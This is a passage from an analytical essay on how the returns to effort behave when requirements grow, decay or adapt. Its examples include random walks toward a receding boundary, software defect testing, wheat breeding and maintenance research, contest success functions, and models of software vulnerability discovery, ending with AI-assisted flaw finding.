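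The growth-factor result also assumes that growth reduces the value of old and new work alike, which is not always true. A tool that automatically checks half of a computer program, for example, may go on checking half of it as the program grows. Each unit of work then keeps the share of the problem that it covered when it was done, and effective effort is the sum of each year's work divided by that year's g. With 100 units a year and a requirement that doubles every ten years, the steadily funded team has 721 effective units after ten years instead of 500, and the total never falls. But growth no longer cancels out. The next unit adds only 0.010 points instead of 0.0145, because it covers a smaller share of the problem than the early units did. Effective effort approaches but never reaches 1,443 units, so the chance of success is still capped at 72 per cent.

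### Random progress and the receding cliff

All the calculations so far assume steady progress. Physics has a useful analogy for random progress towards a moving requirement. In *Life and Death in a Cage and at the Edge of a Cliff*, Krapivsky and Redner considered a drunken daredevil who wanders at random beside a receding cliff and dies on reaching the edge. For research, reaching the edge would represent success.

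If the cliff stays put, the daredevil is certain to reach it eventually, but the average time is infinite because a few very long excursions dominate it. Arrival is also certain if the cliff recedes more slowly than the square root of time, the rate at which random wandering spreads out. If the cliff recedes at a constant speed, the daredevil may never reach it. The borderline case is a cliff that recedes in proportion to the square root of time. The chance of not having arrived then still shrinks towards zero, but as a power of time that depends on how fast the cliff moves compared with the daredevil. For a boundary that moves on an arbitrary schedule, *Non-crossing Brownian paths and Dyson Brownian motion under a moving boundary* (2019) describes an exact calculation as still a challenging problem.

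For constant speed there is a simple formula. As *Sign-time distribution for a random walker with a drifting boundary* points out, a walker facing a boundary that moves at constant speed is equivalent to a walker who drifts while the boundary stands still. Redner (2022), in *A First Look at First-Passage Processes*, gives the odds for a drifting walker between two boundaries. Moving the far boundary off to infinity leaves:

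chance of ever arriving = exp(−v × gap / N)

Here v is the average speed at which the gap widens, and N is the strength of the random movement (the variance of the walker's position grows by 2N a year).

In the earlier example, the problem needs 1,000 units at the start and 50 more each year. If a team's yearly progress varies around an average of 50 units with a standard deviation of 100, N is 5,000 and the team loses ground in some years. The team is then certain to catch up eventually, which it never would at a steady 50. But the average wait is infinite, and by Redner's estimate of the typical arrival time, the team has only even odds of catching up within about 220 years. If it averages 45 units a year, it has a 37 per cent chance of ever catching up, and at 25 units a year the chance is 0.7 per cent. A team that averages 60 is certain to catch up and takes 100 years on average, the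 same time it would take at a steady 60.

Luck therefore matters mostly when effort and requirement are growing at nearly the same pace. When one is clearly growing faster, luck is unlikely to change whether the team catches up. The same is true of the exponential race if the gap is measured in doublings. If the requirement doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, the gap widens by half a doubling a year. Even if luck made the team's progress vary by a whole doubling from year to year, which would be enormous, a team two doublings short would have only about a one in seven chance of ever closing the gap.

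Even these are only the chances that the team catches up with the requirement at least once, so they apply to problems that need solving once. If the solution has to keep meeting the requirement afterwards, a team that on average progresses more slowly than the requirement grows will fall behind again.

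## When finished work comes undone: software defects and crop breeding

Testing a large computer program directly checks the one-over-resources rule, because testers can count the defects each round reveals. A single defect disappears quickly. If it causes a failure in one run in 1,000, and testers fix it as soon as it shows up, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 random tests and a 5 per cent chance of surviving 3,000. The whole program improves much more slowly. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball set out to explain why the chance that the t-th test fails is about k/t, where k is a constant, so that ten times as much testing makes failures only ten times rarer.

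### Why debugging follows the rule

Their explanation is that a large program contains defects of very different frequencies. A defect that strikes in a fraction ε of runs survives t tests with probability e^(−εt). Suppose the defects lie evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many of them strike between once in 100 and once in 1,000 runs as between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. The density of defects at frequency ε is then k/ε, and adding up their contributions gives:

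failure rate after t tests = ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t

Each defect's chance of survival falls exponentially, but once testers have dealt with the frequent defects, the rarer ones are still there.

This is the one-over-resources rule, with tests as the unit of effort. A defect that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 1,000 tests to find, so if defect frequencies are spread evenly on a log scale, the required effort is too, and each doubling of testing finds the same number of defects. This distribution has the same shape as the log-uniform prior, but it describes a real population of defects, as in Cotton-Barratt's fields of graded problems.

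The match holds only if progress is measured by the number of defects found. Late tests find rare defects, which do little harm, so one more test reduces the failure rate by k/t², not k/t. Returns measured by the failure rate therefore diminish faster than the rule predicts.

The main evidence comes from Adams's 1984 review of the history of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems, which was the first to measure the k/t pattern. Brady and colleagues also use Adams's tables to check the spread of defects. They think Adams misdescribed what the tables measure, and on their reading the rarer defects lie evenly on the logarithmic scale, but among the more frequent ones each tenfold range of frequency contains only about a third as many as the range below it. While testers are still working through the more frequent defects, the failure rate should fall roughly as one over the square root of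 the number of tests, so the law fits late testing better than early testing. The check also depends on a disputed reading of one company's records. The derivation has independent support from Bishop and Bloomfield, who published a similar result in 1996 from less general assumptions.

The k/t law also assumes that people use the program in the way testers tested it. Brady and colleagues prove that testing removes as few defects as the tests allow, which they call a version of Murphy's law. All defects outside the tested area remain, and in their experience a second tester often quickly finds important bugs in a program that the first tester had finished with. A program can therefore become less reliable with no change to its code if people start using it in a new way.

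### When new defects keep arriving

Fixing a defect sometimes fails or creates another. Brady and colleagues consider a version in which each attempted fix removes only 0.85 of a defect on average. The failure rate is then about 18 per cent higher at any stage of testing, but it still falls as 1/t because the shortfall is proportional to the number of fixes. Clean-up proportional to the work cancelled out of the marginal return for the same reason. Defects from new features are different because programmers keep adding them no matter how few old defects remain.

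The equation for a steady supply of new defects comes from the biological half of the same work, where the defects are harmful mutations. Mutation adds defects at a rate μ per site in the DNA per generation, and selection removes them, since individuals that carry them are less likely to reproduce. At each site the number of defects settles where additions and removals balance. Adding up A such sites gives:

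failure rate ≈ k/t + Aμ

Here t is the number of generations since the environment changed, and the failure rate is the share of individuals that fail to reproduce. The constant does not depend on how harmful the mutations are, because the more harmful a mutation is, the rarer it becomes.

Brady and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which biologists followed the bacterium *E. coli* for 10,000 generations after a change of environment. Its fitness rose quickly and then levelled off, much as the equation predicts. But the comparison provides little evidence about the constant, because they took its value from the level where fitness flattened out instead of predicting it from a mutation rate. Each population had also grown from a single cell, so it had no inherited variation for selection to act on and must have improved through new favourable mutations, which the equation leaves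 out.

Applying the equation to software under revision is an extension that Brady and colleagues do not make. Suppose k is 10 and programmers introduce one new defect for every 100 tests. (The sum slightly overstates early failures, because new defects take time to show up.)

| Tests so far | Defects found per 1,000 tests, fixed program | Defects found per 1,000 tests, changing program | New defects per 1,000 tests | Net reduction in the changing program |
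|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 10 | 0.1 |

In the changing program, the number of defects found per 1,000 tests falls towards a floor of ten. The net reduction in defects per test still falls as 1/t, exactly as it does in the fixed program. After 100,000 tests, the team finds defects at about a hundred times the rate that the one-over-resources rule predicts, but almost all of them are offset by new defects that the programmers introduce.

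Testing at the floor hardly improves the program from one month to the next, but it is valuable because the program would get worse without it. Suppose the team runs 1,000 tests a month and each new defect causes a failure in one run in 200. If the team stops testing for a month, ten new defects accumulate and the failure rate rises from about 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. Someone deciding whether to pay for the tests needs to compare the failure rates with and without them.

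Once the failure rate reaches its floor, testing for longer at the same pace doesn't lower it, but testing faster does. The floor is the number of new defects per test, so doubling the number of tests per month while programmers introduce defects at the same rate eventually halves the failure rate. Halving the rate at which programmers introduce defects has the same effect.

### The useful stock of past work

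Research can go out of date in a similar way, even when nobody adds anything to the problem. Let the useful stock K be the past work that still counts today, and let δ be the yearly rate at which it loses its value. If people do *a* units of work a year for T years, then:

K = (a/δ) × (1 − e^(−δT))

If workers add 100 units a year and finished work decays at 10 per cent a year, 950 useful units remain after 30 years, from a total effort of 3,000. The stock of useful units can never exceed 1,000, because at that level it loses 100 units a year, as many as the workers add. By year 30, the workers use 95 per cent of their effort to replace losses.

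If returns are logarithmic in K, the work still in date, the value of the next unit of work is proportional to 1/K. The one-over-resources rule uses 1/R, where R is total spending, and so undervalues that unit by a factor of 3.2. In the running example, with required effort between 10 and 10,000 units, counting only the work still in date lowers the chance that enough has been done from 83 to 66 per cent, but raises the gain from the next unit from 0.005 to 0.015 percentage points. After 60 years the rule would be wrong by a factor of six, because R keeps growing after K has stopped growing.

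Unlike a growth factor, decay doesn't cancel out of the marginal return, because it reduces only work already done. A new unit of work counts in full when it is completed, as it does with an added burden.

But the new unit also decays, so the factor of three overstates its lifetime value. Suppose the stock produces a yearly benefit proportional to ln K. An extra unit done in year 30 then produces about 1.4 times as much benefit over the next 30 years as it would if nothing went out of date. Over more than about 54 years, it produces less than it would if nothing went out of date.

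The result depends heavily on the decay rate, which can differ between kinds of work. If half of each year's work were permanent and the other half decayed at 10 per cent, K would be 1,975 after 30 years and the next unit would be worth only 1.5 times what the rule suggests. Economists call this way of calculating a research stock the perpetual inventory method. *Agricultural investments and hunger in Africa modeling potential contributions to SDG2* applies it to farm research and bases the decay rate on whether the research is basic, applied or developmental.

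### A century of flat wheat yields

Crop breeding has the longest record of research going out of date. American farmers harvested only 1.75 bushels more wheat per acre in 1939 than in 1866. Many economists concluded that biological research had achieved almost nothing before hybrid corn in the 1930s, and that machines accounted for the growth in farm productivity. In *The Red Queen and the Hard Reds*, Olmstead and Rhode (2002) argue that yields would have plummeted without a constant supply of new varieties and farming methods.

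In 1919, about 80 per cent of American wheat acreage was planted with varieties that had not existed in North America before 1873. One reason farmers changed varieties was stem rust, a wind-blown fungus that can ruin a crop within weeks. Kubanka, a durum wheat introduced in 1900, survived the rust epidemic of 1904 unharmed, but rusts later evolved to attack it. Breeders replaced it with Mindan in 1918, and replaced Mindan with Carleton and Stewart in 1943. Then a new race of rust, 15B, overcame the resistant durum varieties. Durum yields on the Northern Plains averaged 14.5 bushels per acre from 1941 to 1951, then fell to 9.7 in 1952, 6.2 in 1953 and 3.0 in 1954. They recovered only when farmers had new varieties to plant.

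Insects also forced farmers to change their methods. The maggots of the Hessian fly attack young wheat, so farmers learned to sow winter wheat late. The grain midge, which arrived in the 1820s, made it important to harvest early, which left a narrow window for sowing. In trials at eight places in Illinois over eight years, wheat sown after the recommended date yielded 29 per cent more than wheat sown before it.

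Olmstead and Rhode estimated the total effect by asking what farmers would have harvested in 1909, on the same land, with the varieties of 1839 and no new defences. For the older wheat regions they used the yields of 1839, and for most of the West they cut the actual yields of 1909 by a third. They then subtracted 10 per cent for insects and weeds, or 20 per cent in the West, and a further amount for disease. They estimated the disease loss, about 11.5 per cent nationally, by comparing the three worst years between 1919 and 1939 with the average year. On these assumptions, biological innovation explains about half of the growth in output per hour of labour between 1839 and 1909.

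That half covers more than maintenance research, which prevents losses without adding new gains. It also includes varieties that let farmers grow wheat in places too cold or dry for the old ones, which was a new gain. Nobody observed what would have happened without the research. Olmstead and Rhode chose cautious percentages based on farm trials, loss reports and agronomists' judgement, and did not try to model how pests would have evolved. The collapse of durum wheat is good evidence that neglected yields can fall very far, but it doesn't show how far yields would have fallen on average.

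Removing barberry bushes protected crops from stem rust for longer than any resistant variety did. The rust reproduces sexually on barberry, which can produce new races. After a disastrous epidemic in 1916, the US Department of Agriculture began a campaign that had destroyed about 340 million bushes by 1950. By one estimate, this delayed the rust's arrival each year by about ten days. It also slowed the evolution of new races. Unlike breeding a resistant variety, which adds to the useful stock, removing barberry slows the stock's decay.

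### The Red Queen hypothesis

Olmstead and Rhode took their title from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen had used the same image in 1973. Van Valen concluded from fossil records that, within a given group of organisms, a genus or family that had existed for a long time was about as likely to die out as a young one. The Red Queen hypothesis explained this by proposing that other living things make up much of a species' environment. When one species improves, its competitors, prey or parasites are worse off until they improve too, so adaptation never makes a species permanently safer.

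If adapting were like debugging a fixed program, extinction risk would fall with age, as k/t does. A constant risk corresponds to the floor alone, without the k/t term.

Palaeontologists dispute the finding. Some later analyses show that young genera of marine animals were more likely to die out than old ones, perhaps because older genera tend to have more species and live in more places. But the average risk can fall with age even if each genus's own risk stays the same, because fragile genera die out first and leave the robust ones. The failure rate of a program under test falls for the same reason. Even a constant risk wouldn't prove the hypothesis, since climate changes that affect young and old genera alike could also produce it. The mechanism is much better established for wheat and its pests, because breeders have watched particular varieties lose their resistance.

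### How much research only prevents losses

*Evaluation of the importance and magnitude of agricultural maintenance research* (1987) describes a survey in which scientists at state agricultural experiment stations reported their budgets and the share of their effort that went to maintenance. Sparger, Heisey and colleagues compared the results with those of a second survey in *Is the Share of Agricultural Maintenance Research Rising?* (2010). Maintenance had risen from roughly 35 per cent of research on particular commodities in 1986 to 41 per cent in 2008. It made up about 29 per cent of other agricultural research.

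The figures are scientists' own estimates, and a new variety is hard to classify if it both yields more and resists a new disease, so a six-point rise between two such surveys is weak evidence of a trend. If the rise is real, losses may have become faster, or there may have been less money for anything beyond preventing them. Sparger, Norton and colleagues (2013), in *Is the share of agricultural maintenance research rising in the United States?*, found that research funding, climate, pest control and farmers' choice of products all influence maintenance spending. They also warn that relying more on funders from outside a state may draw research away from maintenance.

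The 1987 work tested for the decay by fitting a statistical model to farm output and past research, rather than relying on opinion. For some commodities the effect of research rose and then declined, as one would expect if the research went out of date, but most of the results were not statistically significant.

A rising maintenance share makes research look less productive when judged only by growth in output. That could contribute to the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, but a rise from 35 to 41 per cent is too small to explain much of such a fall. The rise reduces the share left for new gains from 65 to 59 per cent, so growth per unit of research would fall by only about 9 per cent.

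Field trials offer another way to measure maintenance. Breeders usually estimate their progress by growing old and new varieties side by side. But the old varieties face today's diseases and climate, so they may yield less than they did when they were new, and the gap between old and new then includes that decline. Moser (2026), in *Study: Reported crop yield gains from breeding may be overstated*, summarises a *Nature Communications* article that tried to separate this decline from gains in yield potential, using 849 wheat varieties from 17 locations in Argentina, France, Britain and the United States. Yields improved by about 73 kilograms per hectare for each year of breeding, but only about half of that came from higher yield potential. The rest offset the decline of older varieties.

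At that rate, a variety bred 20 years after another would yield about 1,460 kilograms per hectare more in a side-by-side trial, but about 730 of those kilograms would reflect the decline in the older variety's yield. The breeders' work was still useful, because without it farmers would have suffered that decline, but a forecast of future yields based on the full 73 kilograms a year would be too optimistic. The researchers expect their findings to apply widely to other crops, though they studied only wheat, and they call for trials at many sites that include proper check varieties for comparison.

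*Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments* (Silva, Rijk and colleagues, 2026) estimates a higher gain in yield potential, 83 to 98 kilograms per hectare a year, from Dutch trials run between 1970 and 2016. The trial crops had ample nutrients and were protected from pests and disease. Silva, Rijk and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each variety and each harvest year, then measured how the variety effects rose with the year of release.

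This method can also count decline as progress. If every variety lost 30 kilograms a year as it aged, the model would attribute the loss to steadily worsening harvest years and add an extra 30 kilograms to the estimated gain from each newer variety. The estimate is sound only if crop protection prevented the ageing. It may well have done, at least for diseases that farmers can spray against, and the Netherlands is also an unusually good place to grow wheat. The Dutch figure therefore doesn't refute the lower one, but it suggests that the share of maintenance varies with the place and with how else farmers protect their crops. The share also varies between varieties. AAC Brandon, which reached Canadian growers in 2015, was the country's most widely grown wheat from 2016 to 2025, according to *What Does It Take to Address Adaptation to Climate Change?* (DePauw, 2026).

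### Research spending in a warming climate

Warming lowers yields even if no pest evolves. DePauw puts the loss at about 4 to 7 per cent of the wheat yield for each degree Celsius of warming during the growing season. In *Climate change may outpace current wheat breeding yield improvements in North America*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) analysed records from breeding nurseries between 1960 and 2018 and found a loss of 3.6 per cent per degree for advanced lines of winter wheat. Both sources conclude that climate change could outpace breeding in North America, but they are not independent, because DePauw co-authored the 2022 article.

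Ortiz-Bobea, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Large increases in public R&D investment are needed to avoid declines*, estimated how much research it would take to keep American farm productivity from falling. They used total factor productivity, the ratio of everything farms produce to everything they use. In their model, raising productivity by 1 per cent takes about a 2 per cent rise in the useful stock of public research, whatever the starting level. Past spending counts towards this stock for up to 50 years. Under constant spending the stock levels off, so productivity eventually stagnates too.

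They then estimated the effect of heat from past weather and combined that estimate with climate projections. By 2050, climate change would lower productivity by 7.8 to 13.1 per cent, depending on the emissions scenario. Offsetting that would require a research stock 17 to 28 per cent larger than in 2020. To build it, public spending would have to grow by 5.2 to 7.8 per cent a year from 2021 to 2050, compared with 0.5 per cent a year between 1970 and 2020. The extra cost over the period would be $208 billion to $434 billion just to prevent a decline, and continued growth in productivity would cost more.

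Several steps in this estimate are uncertain. Research and productivity both rose for most of the twentieth century, and two rising series can appear related when they are not. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues rely on theory to argue that the link is real. Research from other countries or industries might also explain some of the productivity growth. Other researchers tried to isolate the effect of public spending and found that a 1 per cent larger research stock raises productivity by about 0.3 per cent, not 0.5. Offsetting a 10 per cent loss takes a 23 per cent larger stock at 0.5 and a 42 per cent larger one at 0.3. In a middle scenario, the estimated loss from climate change by 2025 was 5.6 per cent, with a range from a loss of 11.2 per cent to a gain of 0.2 per cent.

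In this model, if spending grows steadily for long enough, the share that replaces losses settles at the decay rate divided by the sum of the decay rate and the growth rate. With 10 per cent decay and spending growth of 0.5 per cent, about 95 per cent of research would be maintenance, far more than the 41 per cent that scientists reported. The scientists may have counted some maintenance as progress, but crop research as a whole also probably goes out of date much more slowly than 10 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, about three quarters of the work done over 30 years at a constant rate would still be useful, and the next unit would be worth 1.3 times what total spending suggests, compared with three times at 10 per cent.

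In Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues' model, research also takes a long time to start working, and its effect peaks around 30 years after the spending, so the required growth rate depends heavily on the deadline. Offsetting the damage by 2100 instead of 2050 requires spending to grow by only 0.3 to 2.2 per cent a year.

The total cost also depends on when the money is spent. *Large-scale investment in research needed to maintain US agriculture*, from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports an alternative from the version published in 2025, in which a fixed extra $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year would also offset the slowdown. Over 30 years that comes to $66 billion to $114 billion, about a third or less of the cost of steadily growing budgets. Under steady growth, annual spending would rise from about $5 billion to between $23 billion and $48 billion by 2050, and most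 of the extra money would arrive too late to have much effect by then.

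## Opponents who adapt: contests and computer security

Stem rust overcame one wheat variety after another without intending to, whereas a rival lobbyist or a computer hacker is trying to win and may work harder because the other side has. The effort one side needs then depends on its opponent's effort, so there may be no fixed amount of work that settles the matter.

### The simplest contest formula

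Economists study such conflicts with a contest success function, a formula that gives the outcome of a conflict from the efforts of both sides. The simplest version goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. If one side puts in effort e and its opponent puts in o, then:

chance of winning = e / (e + o)

A campaign that spends $1 million against an opponent's $3 million wins one time in four. The marginal return is the slope of this formula:

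marginal return = o / (e + o)²

The table shows the results against an opponent who always spends 100 units. The last column gives the one-over-resources rule, scaled to match the contest at 100 units.

| Own effort | Chance of winning | Gain from the next unit | Gain according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.98 points | 25 points |
| 10 | 9% | 0.83 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 33% | 0.44 points | 0.5 points |
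| 100 | 50% | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| 200 | 67% | 0.11 points | 0.125 points |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.008 points | 0.025 points |

Raising effort from 1 unit to 10 cuts the marginal return by only about a sixth, whereas the rule predicts a tenfold fall. Both efforts are small beside the opponent's 100 units, so one more unit adds nearly the same share of the total in either case. Above 100 units, the return falls faster than the rule predicts. It drops by a factor of 30 between 100 and 1,000 units, because a side that is far ahead has little left to win.

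Neglectedness is therefore a weak guide here. Take two equally important contests, each against an opponent who spends 100 units. The donor's side has spent 1 unit in one and 100 in the other. The next unit is only about four times more valuable in the neglected contest, not a hundred times as the rule implies.

If p is the chance of winning, the marginal return also equals p(1 − p)/e. This is the one-over-resources rule with a multiplier, p(1 − p), that depends on how close the contest is. The multiplier stays between 0.19 and 0.25 as long as neither side spends more than three times as much as the other, so the rule works fairly well in that range.

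Tullock's formula is equivalent to a probability distribution over difficulty that has a single peak on a logarithmic scale, centred on the opponent's effort. Cotton-Barratt simplified a distribution of this kind to one that is uniform over a range on that scale. In a contest, however, the opponent can shift the distribution by changing their effort.

### When the opponent responds

If the opponent raises its effort by one per cent for every one per cent the other side adds, the response exponent β is one, and further work gains nothing, however little effort either side has already put in. If β is smaller, the return on further work is (1 − β) times what it would be against an opponent who does not respond.

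Matching unit for unit has a different effect:

marginal return = (o − e) / (e + o)²

If the opponent matches each added unit, a side with 10 units against 100 still gains 0.74 points from its next unit, compared with 0.83 if the opponent did not respond. It gains because one more unit adds a tenth to the weaker side's effort but only a hundredth to the stronger side's. When both sides have 100 units, the gain is zero. A side with 200 units against 100 loses 0.11 points from its next unit, so it would do better not to add it.

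A sensible opponent would not always match a campaign's effort. Suppose winning is worth 400 units of effort to the opponent, who picks the effort with the best expected payoff. Against a campaign of effort e, that is √(400e) − e, which comes to 53 units against 10, 100 against 100, 83 against 200, and nothing against 400. The opponent therefore raises its effort until the campaign reaches 100 units, then lowers it. The campaign's chance of winning is √(e/400), and its marginal return is proportional to 1/√e, so going from 1 unit to 10 cuts the return by a factor of about three. Real opponents have fixed budgets and grudges, and few calculate like this, but the example shows that an adaptive opponent need not make further work pointless.

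### A contest over undiscovered software flaws

In Tullock's formula, each side's chance of winning stays the same if both sides double their efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in many conflicts the scale of effort matters too. In their example, a wall along a country's whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go round the shorter one.

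They apply the same idea to zero days, which are software flaws that the program's developers and users do not know about. Suppose a program contains N flaws. Attackers with effort A find A of them at random, and defenders with effort F find F of them at random. (F stands for defence effort because D already means required effort.) Defenders patch what they find, so a flaw helps an attacker only if the defenders have missed it, which happens with probability 1 − F/N. As long as neither effort exceeds N:

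usable flaws = A × (1 − F/N)

For a program with 10 flaws, this gives the second and third columns below. The last column, an addition to the model, shows the probability that when an attacker has found exactly five flaws, none of them is usable.

| Defence effort (F) | Usable flaws if attack effort equals F | Usable flaws if attack effort is 5 | Chance that an attacker with 5 flaws can use none |
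|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

When an attacker and a defender search equally hard for flaws, more searching by both helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Brief searches rarely turn up the same flaws, so the attacker finds some that the defender has missed. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain for the attacker alone to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they expect it wherever defenders could in principle cover every point of attack.

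Missile defence is probably an exception. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. In a standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that get through.

With attack effort fixed at 5, each of the first ten units of defence removes half a usable flaw. Returns to defence stay constant until the defenders have found every flaw, then drop to zero. A manager who trusted the one-over-resources rule would value the tenth unit at a tenth of the first and might stop early.

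Stopping early is an even worse mistake if a single flaw is enough to break in. After nine units of defence, the attacker with five flaws still has a 50 per cent chance of holding a usable one. The tenth unit removes that chance, so it lowers the attacker's odds by as much as the first nine together.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently, that the program gains no new flaws during the contest, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. It also has only one round, in which both sides search once and every patch takes effect immediately. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed several of these assumptions and found that the basic mechanism still held when discoveries were correlated or searching had diminishing returns. They suspected that more rounds would not change it either, but had not explored this in depth.

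Defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. In the example with five units on each side, the attacker's usable flaws fall from 2.5 to zero if both sides find the same five.

The assumption of steady discovery matters more. Suppose instead that the flaws lie evenly on a logarithmic scale of difficulty, as in the k/t law for software defects, and that the two sides search independently. Adding up the flaws that the attackers have found and the defenders have missed gives a result that is not in Garfinkel and Dafoe's article:

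usable flaws = k × ln(1 + A/F)

If there are ten flaws in each tenfold range of difficulty, k is 4.3, and the attacker has three usable flaws when both sides put in equal effort. This holds whether each side puts in 100 units or 10,000 because, as in Tullock's contest, only the ratio of the efforts matters. The marginal return to defence is kA/(F(A + F)). When defenders put in much less effort than attackers, this is close to k/F, which is the one-over-resources rule. When they put in much more, it falls as the inverse square of F.

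The phase that favours defenders then begins only when their search reaches the flaws that are hardest to find, so it never begins if the program always has harder ones.

Code that keeps changing violates another assumption. As with ordinary defects, defenders can never finish while programmers keep adding flaws. If programmers add two a month, defenders who find 90 per cent of the undiscovered flaws each month still face more than two by the next search, so the last unit of defence no longer brings lasting safety. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if their tools find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

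Changes to code also cause problems for attackers. Some flaws become "zombies", which attackers can exploit in older versions of a product but not in the latest one, according to a study summarized in Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*. An attacker's collection of flaws therefore loses usefulness over time. RAND, an American research institute, estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years.

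The single round also leaves out the delay between finding a flaw and protecting people from it. RAND found that minor software updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones, but only every 178 days for industrial control systems. If flaws turn up at random times and each fix waits for the next regular update, the average wait is 10 days for a phone and 89 days for a factory or power station, plus the time it takes someone to install the update.

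### Do software flaws run out?

The argument for finishing the search works only if defenders can use up the pool of flaws. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) used a US government database to look for signs that they were doing so. If they were, people should have found fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it aged. Rescorla found no clear decline in any of the four operating systems examined (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). When flaws were grouped by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

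Pooling all 1,391 flaws does produce a decline, but part of it arises because the study covered only a few years, so programs released during it could not yet contain old flaws. Even taken at face value, the fitted curve implies that half the flaws would remain undiscovered after about 2.8 years, though the article gives two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case the search was hardly reducing the number of flaws.

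Rescorla also questioned whether publishing a flaw along with its fix does any good. Every attacker can learn of the flaw from the announcement, and many computers stay unpatched for months. Keeping the flaw secret is risky only if an attacker finds it independently. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, announcing the flaw is worthwhile only if secret attacks would do more than nine times as much damage as the attacks that follow an announcement. Announcements do no such harm in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, because it assumes that a patch protects everyone at once.

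The best evidence that flaws run out comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed it for seven and a half years and fifteen versions. They read old source code to establish when each flaw first appeared, whereas Rescorla had relied on the database's lists of affected versions. They concentrated on flaws present from the start of the study, and reports of these fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

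This was slow progress for a team that cared so much about security. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws found during the study. Of the 140 flaws reported, 87 were old, which is unsurprising because 61 per cent of the code had not changed. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had suggested a faster decline, but the larger dataset showed a later and slower one.

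Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of the decline, and only a logarithmic one fitted acceptably. In that model the rate of discovery falls roughly as one over the time spent, so discoveries in OpenBSD's old code roughly followed the one-over-resources rule. The expected rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42 days. If the same curve continued, the rate would take about another 14 years to halve again. They also estimated that people had found 67.6 per cent of the original flaws. That estimate is less reliable than the downward trend, because a logarithmic model sets no upper limit on the number of flaws.

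Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. The number of reports might have stayed constant while the pool of undiscovered flaws shrank, if more people had joined the search, and OpenBSD's decline might partly reflect a loss of interest in old code. *Software Security Economics* tested the prediction of diminishing returns on three other software systems and found no evidence that the rate of fixes declined. The time between fixes tended to grow, but only very roughly. Most flaws needed only one fix, so finished work seldom had to be redone.

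Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study for RAND, examines the pool from the attackers' side, using data on flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. On average, such a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that somebody else would find and disclose a given flaw within a year was 5.7 per cent. Over the whole period, 40 per cent of the flaws became public.

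These figures suggest that defenders had found only a small part of what attackers knew. But the dataset was small and possibly unusual, and it came from one group. It also counted only discoveries that became public, so it would leave out any second attacker who found the same flaw and kept quiet.

All of these studies describe searches by people with the tools of their time. They suggest that the supply of vulnerabilities slowly shrinks in old code that a dedicated team keeps searching, and they give little reason to expect this elsewhere. But AI may have made the search take so much less effort that these studies are a poor guide to what happens next.

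### AI on both sides of the search

By 2026, AI models could do much of this work. The AI company Anthropic, reporting on cryptographic research by its model Claude Mythos Preview, said the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

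In the optimistic case, such tools let defenders finish their work. A companion article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that continued progress will make it feasible to find and patch every flaw in a given piece of software. Automated tools may also overlap more in the flaws they find than human searchers do. This would favour defenders, who can run the tools on their own code before releasing it and so leave little new for an attacker with similar tools to find.

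An open letter of August 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies offers some sign of this. It credits AI with giving defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

Defenders can also get the tools first, as when OpenAI initially restricted Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. In the program with 10 flaws, if both sides start with 2 units of effort, attackers have 1.6 usable flaws. If only the defenders increase their effort to 8 units, the number falls to 0.4. If attackers later reach 8 too, it returns to 1.6. A head start is therefore most valuable when the defenders use it to find the last two flaws.

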